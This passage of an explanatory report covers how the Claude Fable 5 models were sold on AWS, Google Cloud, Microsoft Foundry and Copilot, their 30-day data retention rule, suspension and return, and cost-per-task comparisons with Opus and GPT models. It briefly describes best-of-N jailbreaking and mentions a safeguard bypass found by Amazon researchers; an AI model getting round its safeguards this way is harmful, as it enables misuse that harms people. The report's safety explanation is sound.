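| Two Canadian regions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Eight European regions, including Stockholm | No | No | Yes |
| 19 regions elsewhere | No | No | Yes |

A customer in Frankfurt can use Fable 5 through a Frankfurt address, but cannot require AWS to process the request in Europe. Under "United States routing", a Canadian customer's requests may be processed in Canada or the United States.

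Stockholm may have been only a point of entry, though its place on the launch list suggested something better for Europeans. The Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod reported in *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) that when it checked on July 1, Stockholm was no longer on the list and AWS had added Ohio, Oregon, Ireland and Tokyo.

Bedrock sells Fable 5 only at its standard service level. The model isn't available at Bedrock's cheaper level for work that isn't urgent, its faster level at a higher price, or its reserved level for customers who commit to a term.

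### Google Cloud

Google made Fable 5 generally available on June 9 through Agent Platform, its service for building software with AI models. The June price guide still called the service Vertex AI. "Generally available" means that the seller considers a product ready for regular business use, rather than a preview. *Claude Fable 5*, Google's brief announcement, mentions neither a waiting list nor a price (Gerstenhaber, 2026).

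Google now has the widest choice of the three clouds in one respect, because by November its customers could use a version of Claude managed by either Google or Anthropic, both with Fable 5.2's fast mode. This mode produces output up to 2.5 times as fast, and Anthropic charges twice the normal price for it, at $16 and $80 per million tokens. Anthropic's own platform and Foundry also offer fast mode, but Bedrock is not listed as offering it.

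### Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft announced Fable 5 on Foundry, Azure's service for building AI applications, on June 9 at $10 and $50. But its documentation from that week labelled the model a preview and listed it in two regions, East US 2 and Sweden Central. As on Bedrock, choosing the European region did not guarantee processing in Europe. InfoQ explains that Sweden Central gave customers a European address, but the work might be done in the United States.

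Microsoft's table of default quotas on June 12 listed zero requests and zero tokens per minute for pay-as-you-go customers on Fable 5, compared with 40 requests and 40,000 tokens per minute on Opus 4.8. Microsoft may have set the Fable 5 quota to zero that day because of the suspension. But if it was zero from the launch, pay-as-you-go customers had to apply for a higher quota before they could send any requests, even though the model was described as "available today".

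Anthropic hosted the model on its own infrastructure in June. This arrangement had already confused a customer in April, when Meyer (2026) asked in *Clarification Need*, on Microsoft's support forum, whose rules governed the data. According to Microsoft's documentation, which Meyer cited, Anthropic ran the Claude models while Microsoft handled identity and billing.

On June 29, Microsoft and Anthropic announced that Claude was generally available on Foundry and now ran on Azure's machines. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, this applied only to Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 at first, and Anthropic still operated both. All other models remained in the older preview, under the name "hosted on Anthropic". Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* noted that the timing was awkward because Anthropic's newest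 models were offline that day.

The change did not affect Fable 5 when the model came back. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* still lists Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 as hosted on Anthropic only. Customers can keep processing inside the United States only for models that run on Azure, which include Opus 4.8 but no Fable model.

Foundry also lacks some features of Anthropic's own API. It has no batch processing. At Fable 5's launch, both services listed output at $50 per million tokens, but the Claude API charged $25 for output in a batch. Foundry also doesn't support Anthropic's server-side fallback to another model, so customers have to handle the fallback in their own software.

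Microsoft bills for all of this in Claude Consumption Units, which it counts hourly and charges for at the end of the month. They are only a billing unit, so customers don't buy them in advance or have a balance to use up.

### GitHub Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft also put Fable 5 into two finished products. One is GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. GitHub offered Fable 5 on the Pro+, Max, Business and Enterprise plans and charged Anthropic's list price for the tokens (GitHub, 2026). Developers could choose it in most of the common programming tools, including Visual Studio Code, Xcode and the JetBrains editors.

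On Business and Enterprise plans, an administrator had to switch the model on first. GitHub treated that step as acknowledgement that Anthropic would keep the organisation's prompts and outputs for up to 30 days. GitHub has kept this arrangement for later models. Its *Global model policy generally available* (2026) announces a default setting that can approve new models automatically, but models that require data retention stay off until an administrator enables them.

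In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, Fable 5 was available in Cowork, a tool for longer tasks, but only to organisations in Microsoft's Frontier preview programme. A few customers could also try it in Excel and PowerPoint. According to the notice to administrators, which the IT company itelio republished as *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 available in Copilot Cowork (Frontier)*, the model was meant for evaluation and experiments, not production use. It was off by default, and administrators could turn it on for selected people. Those people then saw a message that the model's provider would retain their prompts and responses.

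Without these switches, an employee could have picked Fable 5 from a menu and sent a confidential contract to a company with which their employer had no agreement. The switches also meant that many Copilot licence holders never had Fable 5 in June, because administrators had only three days to get a new data policy approved.

### The same price, with 10% more for a fixed location

| Where the customer buys | Standard price, input and output | Price with a fixed location | Location |
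|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | $10 and $50 | $11 and $55 | United States |
| Claude Platform on AWS | $10 and $50 | $11 and $55 | United States |
| Amazon Bedrock | $10 and $50 | $11 and $55 | Single region or United States routing |
| Google Cloud | $10 and $50 | $11 and $55, by the 10% rule | Google's regional addresses |
| Microsoft Foundry | $10 and $50 | Not offered | None |

The $11 and $55 listed for Bedrock almost certainly include a surcharge for location rather than a mark-up by Amazon. Both figures are exactly 1.1 times the standard price, and since Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's price list has included a 10% premium for regional endpoints on both Bedrock and Google Cloud. An endpoint is the address to which a program sends its requests. A global endpoint lets the cloud use whichever data centre has room, while a regional endpoint restricts that choice.

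Google's regional price follows from the same rule, but applies only where Google has a regional endpoint for the model. If the surcharge covers every kind of token, as Anthropic's own does, the large programming job that cost $58 with five-minute caching would cost $63.80. The surcharge raises Fable 5.2's current prices from $8 and $40 to $8.80 and $44.

For most European companies, the problem was that Bedrock offered no guarantee, at any price, that Fable 5 would process their requests in Europe.

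### The 30-day retention rule

Businesses with strict privacy rules often use AI models under zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not store prompts or answers after completing a request. Anthropic stopped allowing this for Mythos-class models on June 9, and *Data retention practices for Covered Models* extends the ban to any future model of similar ability. The change did not affect subscribers to the Claude apps, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Opus 4.8 and older models kept their existing terms.

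Anthropic wants the data because some attacks can't be detected from a single request. Its example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Each version might pass for a clumsy but innocent question, so a system that deletes each request after answering it would miss a pattern that is clear across 300 requests from one account.

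The rule limits what Anthropic may do with the data it holds:

- **Automated checks:** Its systems may analyse stored prompts and answers together for signs of misuse.
- **Human review:** Its staff can't read the conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers may do so in particular cases, such as when the automated systems flag something, and a log that they cannot alter records each time.
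- **Deletion:** Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days, unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.
- **Training:** Anthropic does not use the retained data to train its models.

### How the rule worked on Bedrock

Besides agreeing to storage, Bedrock customers had to set their account to a mode called "provider_data_share" before AWS would accept a request for Fable 5. This mode allowed AWS to pass prompts and answers to Anthropic. AWS listed it as the only permitted mode for the model in its June documentation. At launch, customers could change the mode only with a programming command, because AWS had not built a button for it.

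AWS warned near the end of its launch post that the data of customers who opted in would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". Its shorter, same-day product announcement described Bedrock as keeping data within AWS infrastructure. That was true of every other Claude model on Bedrock, but a customer who read only the announcement would have been misled about Fable 5.

Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued in Securosis that AWS had given up Bedrock's main advantage, its position as a neutral party between companies and model makers. He thought this reduced Bedrock to Anthropic's own service with fewer features. He attributed the requirement to Anthropic but blamed AWS for the rollout. AWS released the new setting in the same minute as the model and gave security teams no notice. Companies could block the setting across all their accounts, but AWS mentioned this only deep in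 the documentation. Alarms based on Bedrock's ordinary logs would also have missed the change, because AWS recorded it under a different name.

AWS has since changed the arrangement that Farris criticised. Under the current rules in AWS's *Data retention*, customers choose a mode called "aws_review", in which AWS stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days, carries out any human review itself and shares nothing with Anthropic. Customers who had already set the June mode can keep it, since it now has the same effect. This version of the rules also covers Fable 5.1, so it dates from September or later.

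| | Bedrock in June | Bedrock now |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the customer must choose | provider_data_share | aws_review |
| Storage period | 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Who may review the content | Anthropic | AWS |
| Does the content leave AWS? | Yes | No |

When AWS sends a request to another region, it also stores the data there, which is a problem for companies outside the United States. A company in Frankfurt, for example, can use Fable 5 only with worldwide routing, so AWS may keep its prompts in Ohio or Tokyo for a month.

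On Google Cloud, customers also have to turn retention on, and the stored data stays with Google. On Foundry, customers with zero data retention need a separate Azure subscription for Fable models, so the retention rule doesn't affect their other work. Anthropic runs Fable on its own machines there, so it presumably holds the stored data.

### Which customers could not accept it

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing their data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. That overstates the GDPR's restrictions, since a supplier can store personal data if the company has a legal basis and the right contract. But companies did face extra paperwork. InfoQ lists amended data agreements, a new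 entry on the list of suppliers who handle personal data, and a new legal review of every task that would use Fable 5. A company that had spent months getting Bedrock approved would have to redo much of that work for one model.

US law requires healthcare companies to sign a business associate agreement with any supplier that handles patient records for them. One Reddit user quoted by InfoQ had such an agreement with AWS, used Bedrock for that reason, and asked whether Anthropic would sign one for data that came through Bedrock. Until the company had an answer, it could not legally send patient records to Fable 5.

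A German user called the rule a "deal breaker" and expected many European companies to feel the same. Farris added that the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data from American companies even if they store it abroad, would apply to whatever Anthropic kept. That is correct, but the law already covered data stored by AWS, Google and Microsoft, which are also American companies. Sharing data with Anthropic added another company that might receive such a demand.

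Companies that could not accept data retention could still use Opus 4.8. AWS recommended that those willing to try Fable 5 set up a separate Bedrock project for it and leave their other work under zero retention.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its answer to these customers on September 1, together with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the data still exists for a period but the customer holds it. The customer can choose any of three features:

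- **Storage:** The record of prompts and answers sits in the customer's own account at Amazon, Microsoft or Google.
- **Encryption keys:** The customer controls the keys that make the data readable.
- **Automated review:** Anthropic's software searches recent traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to build cyberweapons, and for signs of stolen passwords. It sends any warning to the customer, whose own staff investigate. No Anthropic employee has to read anything.

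This design deals with most of the objections from June. A bank doesn't need to add Anthropic to its list of companies that store customer data, and a law firm can have its own lawyers review flagged documents that are legally privileged. Anthropic worked on the design with more than 100 companies, including a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest US banks.

The system is free, but the customer pays the cloud provider to store and move the data. These fees should be small for text. At four characters per token, a billion tokens take up about four gigabytes, which cost around ten cents a month to store at Amazon's usual rate.

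OpenAI had previewed a similar system on August 19, less than two weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a system that would send OpenAI a narrow safety signal while the prompts stay on the customer's machines, or with OpenAI, encrypted with the customer's keys. Competition may have affected the date of Anthropic's announcement, but OpenAI's preview can't have prompted the whole project, because Anthropic couldn't have consulted 100 large companies in 13 days.

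Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) was not yet available in late November, though Anthropic had aimed for broad availability "later this fall". According to Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2, eligible customers can use Fable models with zero data retention "until EFS is available". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* gives December 31, 2026 as the end of the zero-retention exception on Bedrock, and describes customer-controlled storage and keys there as planned.

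| Customer | Rule for Fable models now |
|---|---|
| Business that Anthropic has accepted as eligible | Zero retention until the new system is ready, or through December 31 on Bedrock |
| Any other business | 30-day retention |
| Subscriber to the Claude apps | Anthropic's usual retention for consumers |

Anthropic decides which companies are eligible. Companies apply through the form on Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, but applying does not guarantee acceptance. GitHub (2026) announced in September that some eligible companies can also use Fable 5.1 in GitHub Copilot without retention. The CX Today headline that Anthropic dropped the retention requirement is therefore right only for this group.

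The exception is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reasons for the rule. In June, Anthropic considered 30 days of data necessary to catch attacks spread over many requests, but from September it went without that data for some of its largest customers, before the replacement existed. Large banks are unlikely to attack anyone with Claude, which may be why Anthropic thought the risk acceptable for a few months. But in the same announcement it warned of criminals using stolen company passwords, and a well-known customer's account would be as useful to them as any other.

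### How each cloud lost the model and got it back

| Where | Lost | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own apps and API | June 12 | July 1 |
| Amazon Bedrock | June 12 | July 1 |
| Google Cloud | June 12 | Early July, exact day unconfirmed |
| Microsoft Foundry | June 12 | Early July, exact day unconfirmed |
| GitHub Copilot | June 12 | July 1 |

The government's order followed a report by Amazon researchers about a way around the model's safeguards, and it applied wherever customers bought the model. Anthropic asked its partners to switch the model off, and AWS revoked access for all users the same day. GitHub removed it from every version of Copilot and apologised for the disruption. A company that had arranged to buy Fable 5 from two clouds as a precaution lost access on both. Software that could switch to another Claude model kept working, with some loss of quality.

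After Fable 5 was suspended, companies on Bedrock that had agreed to share data to try it still had the data-sharing setting switched on, and InfoQ advised them to restore the stricter default. Under AWS's current rules, the setting does not affect models that allow zero retention, such as Opus 4.8. But leaving it on would have let staff use Fable 5 again as soon as the model returned, without new approval from the company.

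When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it gave no date for the cloud platforms, but the model was back on Bedrock almost immediately. A Classmethod engineer got a response from it there at 3:50 pm Japanese time (2:50 am in New York) on July 1. The model worked only through United States routing. Worldwide routing, the only kind available in Europe and Asia in November, produced errors that morning, as did the newer of Bedrock's two endpoints.

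GitHub announced on X on July 1 that Fable 5 was available again in Copilot (post reproduced in TraeAI, 2026). Google Cloud and Foundry customers regained access soon afterwards, and the model on Foundry still ran on Anthropic's own machines.

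## Was Fable 5 worth twice the price, and did later models change the answer?

For most work, Fable 5 was not worth twice the price of Opus 4.8. On the broadest test in June, it scored a few points higher and cost twice as much to run. It could be worth the price on long, difficult jobs where Opus 4.8 often failed, though most of the evidence comes from customers' accounts. The case for Fable 5 weakened in late July, when Anthropic released Opus 5, which matched it on many tests at half the token price. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 were cheaper to use, and on some programming work they cost less per task than the Opus models of the time.

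### The cost of a finished task

Customers pay for tokens, but they want finished work. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues compared what models cost on the same tasks and found that the model with cheaper tokens cost more to use in about a third of 336 comparisons.

In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Opus 4.7 cost $89.90 per AI research task and GPT-5.5 cost $16.50, although their input prices were the same and Opus 4.7's output price was lower. Their scores were close, at 0.790 and 0.772. The cost can also vary for a single model. *Harness or Model?* (2026) tested Opus 4.8 in two agent programs at the same list prices. A solved task cost $3.10 in one and $5.07 in the other, mainly because the second re-read more text.

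*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) includes the cost of failed attempts with a simple formula:

**Cost of a finished task = cost of one attempt ÷ success rate**

The large programming job that cost $53 on Fable 5 cost $26.50 on Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 succeeded half the time, a customer would need two attempts on average and would also pay $53.

Fable 5 cost exactly twice as much as Opus 4.8 for every kind of token. If both models succeeded equally often, Fable 5 was cheaper per finished task only if it used less than half as many tokens. If their success rates differed, its token use as a share of Opus 4.8's had to be less than half the ratio of Fable 5's success rate to Opus 4.8's.

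| Opus 4.8 succeeds | Fable 5 succeeds | Fable 5 breaks even with |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 80% | 50% of Opus 4.8's tokens |
| 60% | 90% | 75% |
| 45% | 90% | 100% |
| 30% | 90% | 150% |
| Never | Sometimes | Any number |

The rule assumes that a failed task is worth trying again and that the customer notices the failure, but neither is always true. A model that misunderstands a problem may fail the same way every time, and someone has to check the work before deciding to repeat it.

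### What the tests showed in June

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, evaluated Fable 5 with Anthropic's support before the model's release. Its Intelligence Index combined ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and office work. Fable 5 scored 64.9 at its highest effort setting, about five points more than GPT-5.5, the best model from any other company. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in about 8% of tasks.

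The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* compared that score with the cost of running the whole index, which was $9,940 for Fable 5 and $4,970 for Opus 4.8. It put the performance gain at 5.7%, which implies a score of about 61.4 for Opus 4.8. Since the cost exactly doubled along with the token price, the two models must have used about the same number of tokens. If we treat the scores as success rates, Fable 5 would have matched Opus 4.8's cost per success only by using 53% as many tokens, so it was far from breaking even.

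The 5.7% figure is a poor measure of what a buyer gained. An average over ten tests includes many questions that both models answer correctly, which a sensible customer would send to the cheaper one. Results on the harder tests were better for Fable 5. It scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects, more than seven points above Opus 4.8. Running that test cost about $2,174, only 10% more than the most expensive run of any earlier Opus model. If that earlier run was Opus 4.8's, Fable 5 cost slightly less per correct answer.

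The Decoder also reported a 2.2% gain on GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, where Fable 5 had an Elo rating of 1,932 and Opus 4.8 had 1,890. Percentages mean little here because Elo ratings have no natural zero. A 42-point lead means that Fable 5's work would win about 56% of direct comparisons with Opus 4.8's.

The fallback makes the June scores harder to interpret. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, but much lower when testers counted refusals as failures. A biologist or security engineer would have got much less from the model than the higher ranking suggested.

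Cognition's FrontierCode was a better test of the work Anthropic recommended Fable 5 for. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 programming tasks written by the maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. A solution has to work and be good enough for the maintainer to accept into the project. It scores zero if it fails any essential requirement, such as changing only the relevant files. Each model attempts each task five times at every effort setting.

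The day before Fable 5's release, Opus 4.8 led FrontierCode's hardest 50 tasks with 13.4%, and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Fable 5 then took first place on the benchmark. Cognition's *Update on Claude Fable 5 in Devin* (2026) said Fable 5 scored higher without using far more output, but gave no cost per task. Cognition knows this kind of work well, but it isn't a neutral judge of whether these models are worth paying for, because it sells Devin, a programming agent that runs on them.

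### Fable 5 against GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 still cost $5 for input and $30 for output in September, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). Fable 5 cost twice as much for input and two thirds more for output. The gap per task could be much larger, because GPT-5.5 often used far fewer tokens. On FrontierCode, GPT-5.5 used as few as a quarter of the tokens that Opus 4.8 used.

*GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 110 programming tasks from video games. Each agent had an hour to add a missing feature to an existing game. The researchers then ran hidden tests inside the game and counted a solution only if it passed all of them.

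| Model and effort setting | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved task | Output tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, max | 51 | $19.56 | $42.20 | 116,000 |
| Opus 4.8, max | 35 | $10.72 | $33.70 | 146,000 |
| Opus 4.8, high | 25 | $5.08 | $22.36 | 62,000 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 38 | $2.42 | $7.01 | 17,000 |

Each solved task cost 25% more on Fable 5 than on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 wrote 21% less at the same setting, which supports Anthropic's claim that it used tokens more efficiently. But judging by its cost, it used only about 9% fewer tokens of all kinds, and it would have needed to use about 27% fewer to match Opus 4.8's cost per solved task.

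GPT-5.5 was much cheaper than both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. It solved three quarters as many tasks as Fable 5 for an eighth of the cost per attempt. Fable 5's lead in tasks solved is uncertain, because each model tried each task only once and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between Fable 5 and either GPT-5.5 at high effort or Opus 4.8 at max effort.

This is some of the best independent evidence on Fable 5's value, but La and colleagues tested the model only at max effort. Anthropic's default was high, and a lower setting would probably have cost much less. The jobs also lasted an hour at most, so the results can't show whether a model stays on course for a day or more.

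In at least one test, Fable 5 saved enough tokens to make up for its price, even on work unrelated to large software projects. In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026), agents wrote programs to control fluid flow. Fable 5 used the fewest tokens and cost $9.13 per unit of score, compared with $10.53 for OpenAI's Codex and $14.53 for another Claude agent.

### Opus 5 at half the price

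Anthropic released Opus 5 in late July at $5 and $25 per million tokens, the same price as Opus 4.8. By then, customers had been able to use Fable 5 for less than four weeks in total. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* described the new model as close to Fable 5 in intelligence at half the price.

Independent testing mostly agreed. In Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026), the models had these results at max effort:

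| Model | Index score in July | Cost per index task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 61 | $2.03 |
| Fable 5 | 60 | $2.75 |
| Opus 4.8 | 56 | $1.80 |

Fable 5's score of 60 can't be compared with its 64.9 in June, because Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index from time to time. The model did not get worse. Scores and costs are comparable only within one version of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* now gives that newer, stronger model a score of only 50, at $10.85 per task.

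Opus 5 scored almost the same as Fable 5 and cost 26% less per task. Its price per token was half of Fable 5's, but Fable 5 used only about two thirds as many tokens. Fable 5 would have had to use about half as many to cost the same per task.

Fable 5 was worse value on other tests. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that on CursorBench 3.2, a programming test, Opus 5 scored 70% at $8.23 per task and Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, Anthropic said that Opus 5 beat Fable 5's best result for just over a third of the cost. Cognition's *Claude Opus 5 is now available in Devin* (2026) reports that Opus 5 scored close to Fable 5 on FrontierCode at half the cost.

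Opus 5 also had practical advantages. Anthropic did not require 30-day retention for it and expected its cybersecurity classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. It was the strongest model included in the Pro plan, so Pro subscribers got a model close to Fable 5 only days after losing included access to Fable 5 itself.

After July, a buyer needed a specific reason to choose Fable 5. It still did better on factual knowledge, which Artificial Analysis attributed to the models' sizes, and it could be useful on jobs too long for these tests.

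### Cheaper re-reading in Fable 5.1

In September, the price of cache reads on Fable 5.1 fell from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens, half the Opus 5 price. Its other tokens still cost twice as much as Opus 5's. The old break-even rule therefore no longer applied, and whether Fable 5.1 was worth its price depended on how much of a job consisted of cache reads.

Cognition's *Fable 5.1 in Devin and Why It’s Cheaper than Opus 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 63.6 on FrontierCode at medium effort, compared with 62.8 for Fable 5.

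| Cost per FrontierCode task | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $1.07 | $0.66 |
| New input | $0.84 | $0.54 |
| Cache reads | $0.77 | $2.31 |
| Total | $2.68 | $3.51 |

Fable 5 cost $5.84 per task. Fable 5.1 would have cost $4.99 without the price cut, so most of the saving came from cheaper cache reads and the rest from using fewer tokens.

Fable 5.1 cost less overall than Opus 5 because of its price cut and because it used a third fewer tokens. The price cut alone would not have been enough, since Anthropic charged $2.68 for Fable 5.1's tokens and the same number would have cost about $2.50 at Opus 5's prices.

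In a long enough conversation, Fable 5.1 can be cheaper than Opus 5 even if both models use the same number of tokens. Suppose each step adds 10,000 tokens to the conversation, of which the model writes 1,000. After 40 steps, the bill is $8.95 on Fable 5.1 and $7.40 on Opus 5. After 80 steps, it is $21.90 on Fable 5.1 and $22.80 on Opus 5, because most of the tokens processed are re-read from earlier steps.

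Fable 5.1 had less of an advantage in other tests. *SWE-Clar* (2026) had agents ask a client questions and then build software from scratch. Fable 5.1 cost $11.03 per task and met 86.7% of the requirements, while Opus 5 cost $9.69 and met 87.2%. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), storing new text in the cache made up 74% of Fable 5.1's cost, so the cheaper cache reads saved little. The newer Opus 5.5 scored higher on that test and cost less, and OpenAI's Astra at medium effort scored slightly higher than Fable 5.1 at about a quarter of the cost.

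The effort setting mattered more for Fable 5.1 than it had for Fable 5. On September 1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 at max effort cost $3.76 per index task, 20% more than Fable 5's $3.14, because it wrote about 1.7 times as much. It scored 66, compared with 62 for Fable 5. One setting lower, Fable 5.1 cost $2.72 and scored 65, beating Fable 5 on both cost and score. Opus 5 was still cheaper at $2.34 and scored 63.

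### The $53 job at later prices

The table reprices the large programming job, assuming that every model uses the same 2 million new, 18 million cached and 300,000 output tokens.

| Model | Input and output price | Cache read price | New input | Cache reads | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | $10 and $50 | $1.00 | $20.00 | $18.00 | $15.00 | $53.00 |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 and $50 | $0.25 | $20.00 | $4.50 | $15.00 | $39.50 |
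| Fable 5.2 | $8 and $40 | $0.20 | $16.00 | $3.60 | $12.00 | $31.60 |
| Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | $5 and $25 | $0.50 | $10.00 | $9.00 | $7.50 | $26.50 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 and $20 | $0.20 | $8.00 | $3.60 | $6.00 | $17.60 |

The job costs 25% less on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, in line with the savings Anthropic estimated for typical work. Anthropic estimated that customers would save up to 45% on heavily agentic work.

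The price cut saves customers three quarters of what they used to spend on cache reads. Cache reads made up 34% of the old bill for this job, and they would have to make up 60% for a customer to save 45% overall. Real agents can reach that share. In *Harness or Model?*, cache reads made up 58% to 65% of Opus 4.8's costs, and the same shares on Fable 5 would have meant a saving of 44% to 49%.

Cognition expected Devin's users to save 10% to 25% on real work, despite the 54% drop on its own test. Devin divides work among several models, so a cheaper Fable lowers only part of the bill.

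### Why subscribers did not see the saving

In *Two Meters*, the programmer paddo (2026) priced ten days of Claude Code use at API rates. Cache reads were 67% of the cost on Fable 5, and the price cut saved 43% on Fable 5.1. But the saving applied only, in Anthropic's words, "wherever usage is billed by token", and Max plans have usage limits instead.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how those limits count cache reads, or whether Anthropic changed this when the API price fell. Fable 5.1 wrote 22% more per step in paddo's records. If the limits still counted tokens the same way, subscribers would have reached their limits sooner while API customers' bills fell.

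Two days after the release, some Max subscribers on Reddit reported reaching the five-hour limit in 15 to 20 minutes. Many of them were using high effort settings or running several agents at once, so their experience was probably worse than average. One user who tested two accounts estimated getting a quarter to a third as much time with Fable as the day before.

The price cut did help anyone paying with usage credits, which meant Pro subscribers and those Max subscribers who had gone past a limit.

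### Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5

When Fable 5.2 came out on November 9, it was 20% cheaper per token than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and twice as expensive as Opus 5.5 and Meta's Muse Wonder (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Cache reads cost the same on Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, so an agentic job costs less than twice as much on Fable 5.2 as on Opus 5.5. In the table above, it costs 1.8 times as much.

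On FrontierCode 2.0, a newer version of Cognition's test, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at high effort. Opus 5.5 needed max effort to get nearly the same score, which cost $12.82 per task. Fable 5.2 therefore cost about half as much for that quality of code, even though its tokens were twice the price. But at max effort, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did one setting down. These figures come from Anthropic's own report on the model.

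Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 in success rate varies widely by type of work. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on freelance projects, Anthropic lists 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and 21.3% for Opus 5.5. At those rates, the two would cost about the same per finished project if they used the same number of tokens per attempt. On the computer-use test OSWorld 2.1, the scores are 89.3% and 87.2%, so Opus 5.5 is the better buy unless Fable 5.2 uses roughly half as many tokens. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday programming and office work.

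After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in mid-November, Artificial Analysis found that they offered the best score for the money at most price levels, though Fable 5.2 still had the highest score overall.

### Which work justified the higher price

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's lead grew with the length and complexity of the task. Its best-known example was a migration across Stripe's codebase of 50 million lines, a two-month job that Anthropic said was finished in a day. If a line averages ten tokens, reading the whole codebase once would cost $5,000 on Fable 5 and $2,500 on Opus 4.8. The $2,500 difference is tiny compared with two months of a team's salaries.

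But that compares a model with people. To know whether Fable 5 was worth twice the price of Opus 4.8, we would need to know how Opus 4.8 would have done on the same migration, and Anthropic's account doesn't include that or the bill. If Opus 4.8 could have finished the job in three days, Stripe might have saved money by using it.

Cognition's account comes closer to comparing Fable with earlier models. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Cognition's Silas Alberti says that agents before Fable could stay on task for a few minutes, or perhaps an hour. An earlier Opus model had finished a database migration but introduced several subtle bugs. When Cognition's engineers investigated failures in their systems, earlier models tended to stop at the first plausible cause. The account is useful because Cognition runs many agents, but Anthropic selected and published it, and it includes no success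 rates or costs.

The cost of reviewing attempts is a stronger reason to buy the more expensive model. In the game-programming test, Fable 5 cost more in tokens per solved task than Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.8 needed more attempts per success, and someone has to review each attempt. Fable 5 becomes cheaper overall once a review costs more than about $8.60, which is less than nine minutes of work for an engineer who costs $60 an hour. For Fable 5 to be cheaper than GPT-5.5, a review would have to cost more than about $48, or 48 minutes of the same engineer's time. These thresholds assume the measured success rates are accurate, but the differences between them may be partly luck.

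Fable 5 was a poor choice for short, easily checked problems that cheaper models usually solve. Moon gave several models 30 problems from AIME, a US high-school mathematics contest.

| Model | Correct answers | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 30 of 30 | 21.6 cents |
| Sonnet 5 | 137 of 150, in five rounds | 7.7 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28 of 30 | 2.5 cents |

Fable 5 solved two more problems than GPT-5.6 Terra for an extra $5.78, or $2.89 for each additional correct answer. That might be worth paying if a mistake is expensive, but 30 problems are too few to establish that Fable 5 is more accurate. Its costs were also unpredictable. The median answer cost 10 cents, and the most expensive cost $1.99.

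Many customers could split a job between models. Cognition's Devin Fusion used expensive models for planning and review and cheaper ones for most of the work. It scored 63.2 on FrontierCode at $1.43 per task, almost the same score as Fable 5.1 alone for about half the cost. Cognition sells this system and so has an interest in the result, but some subscribers had divided work between Fable 5 and cheaper models in a similar way in June.
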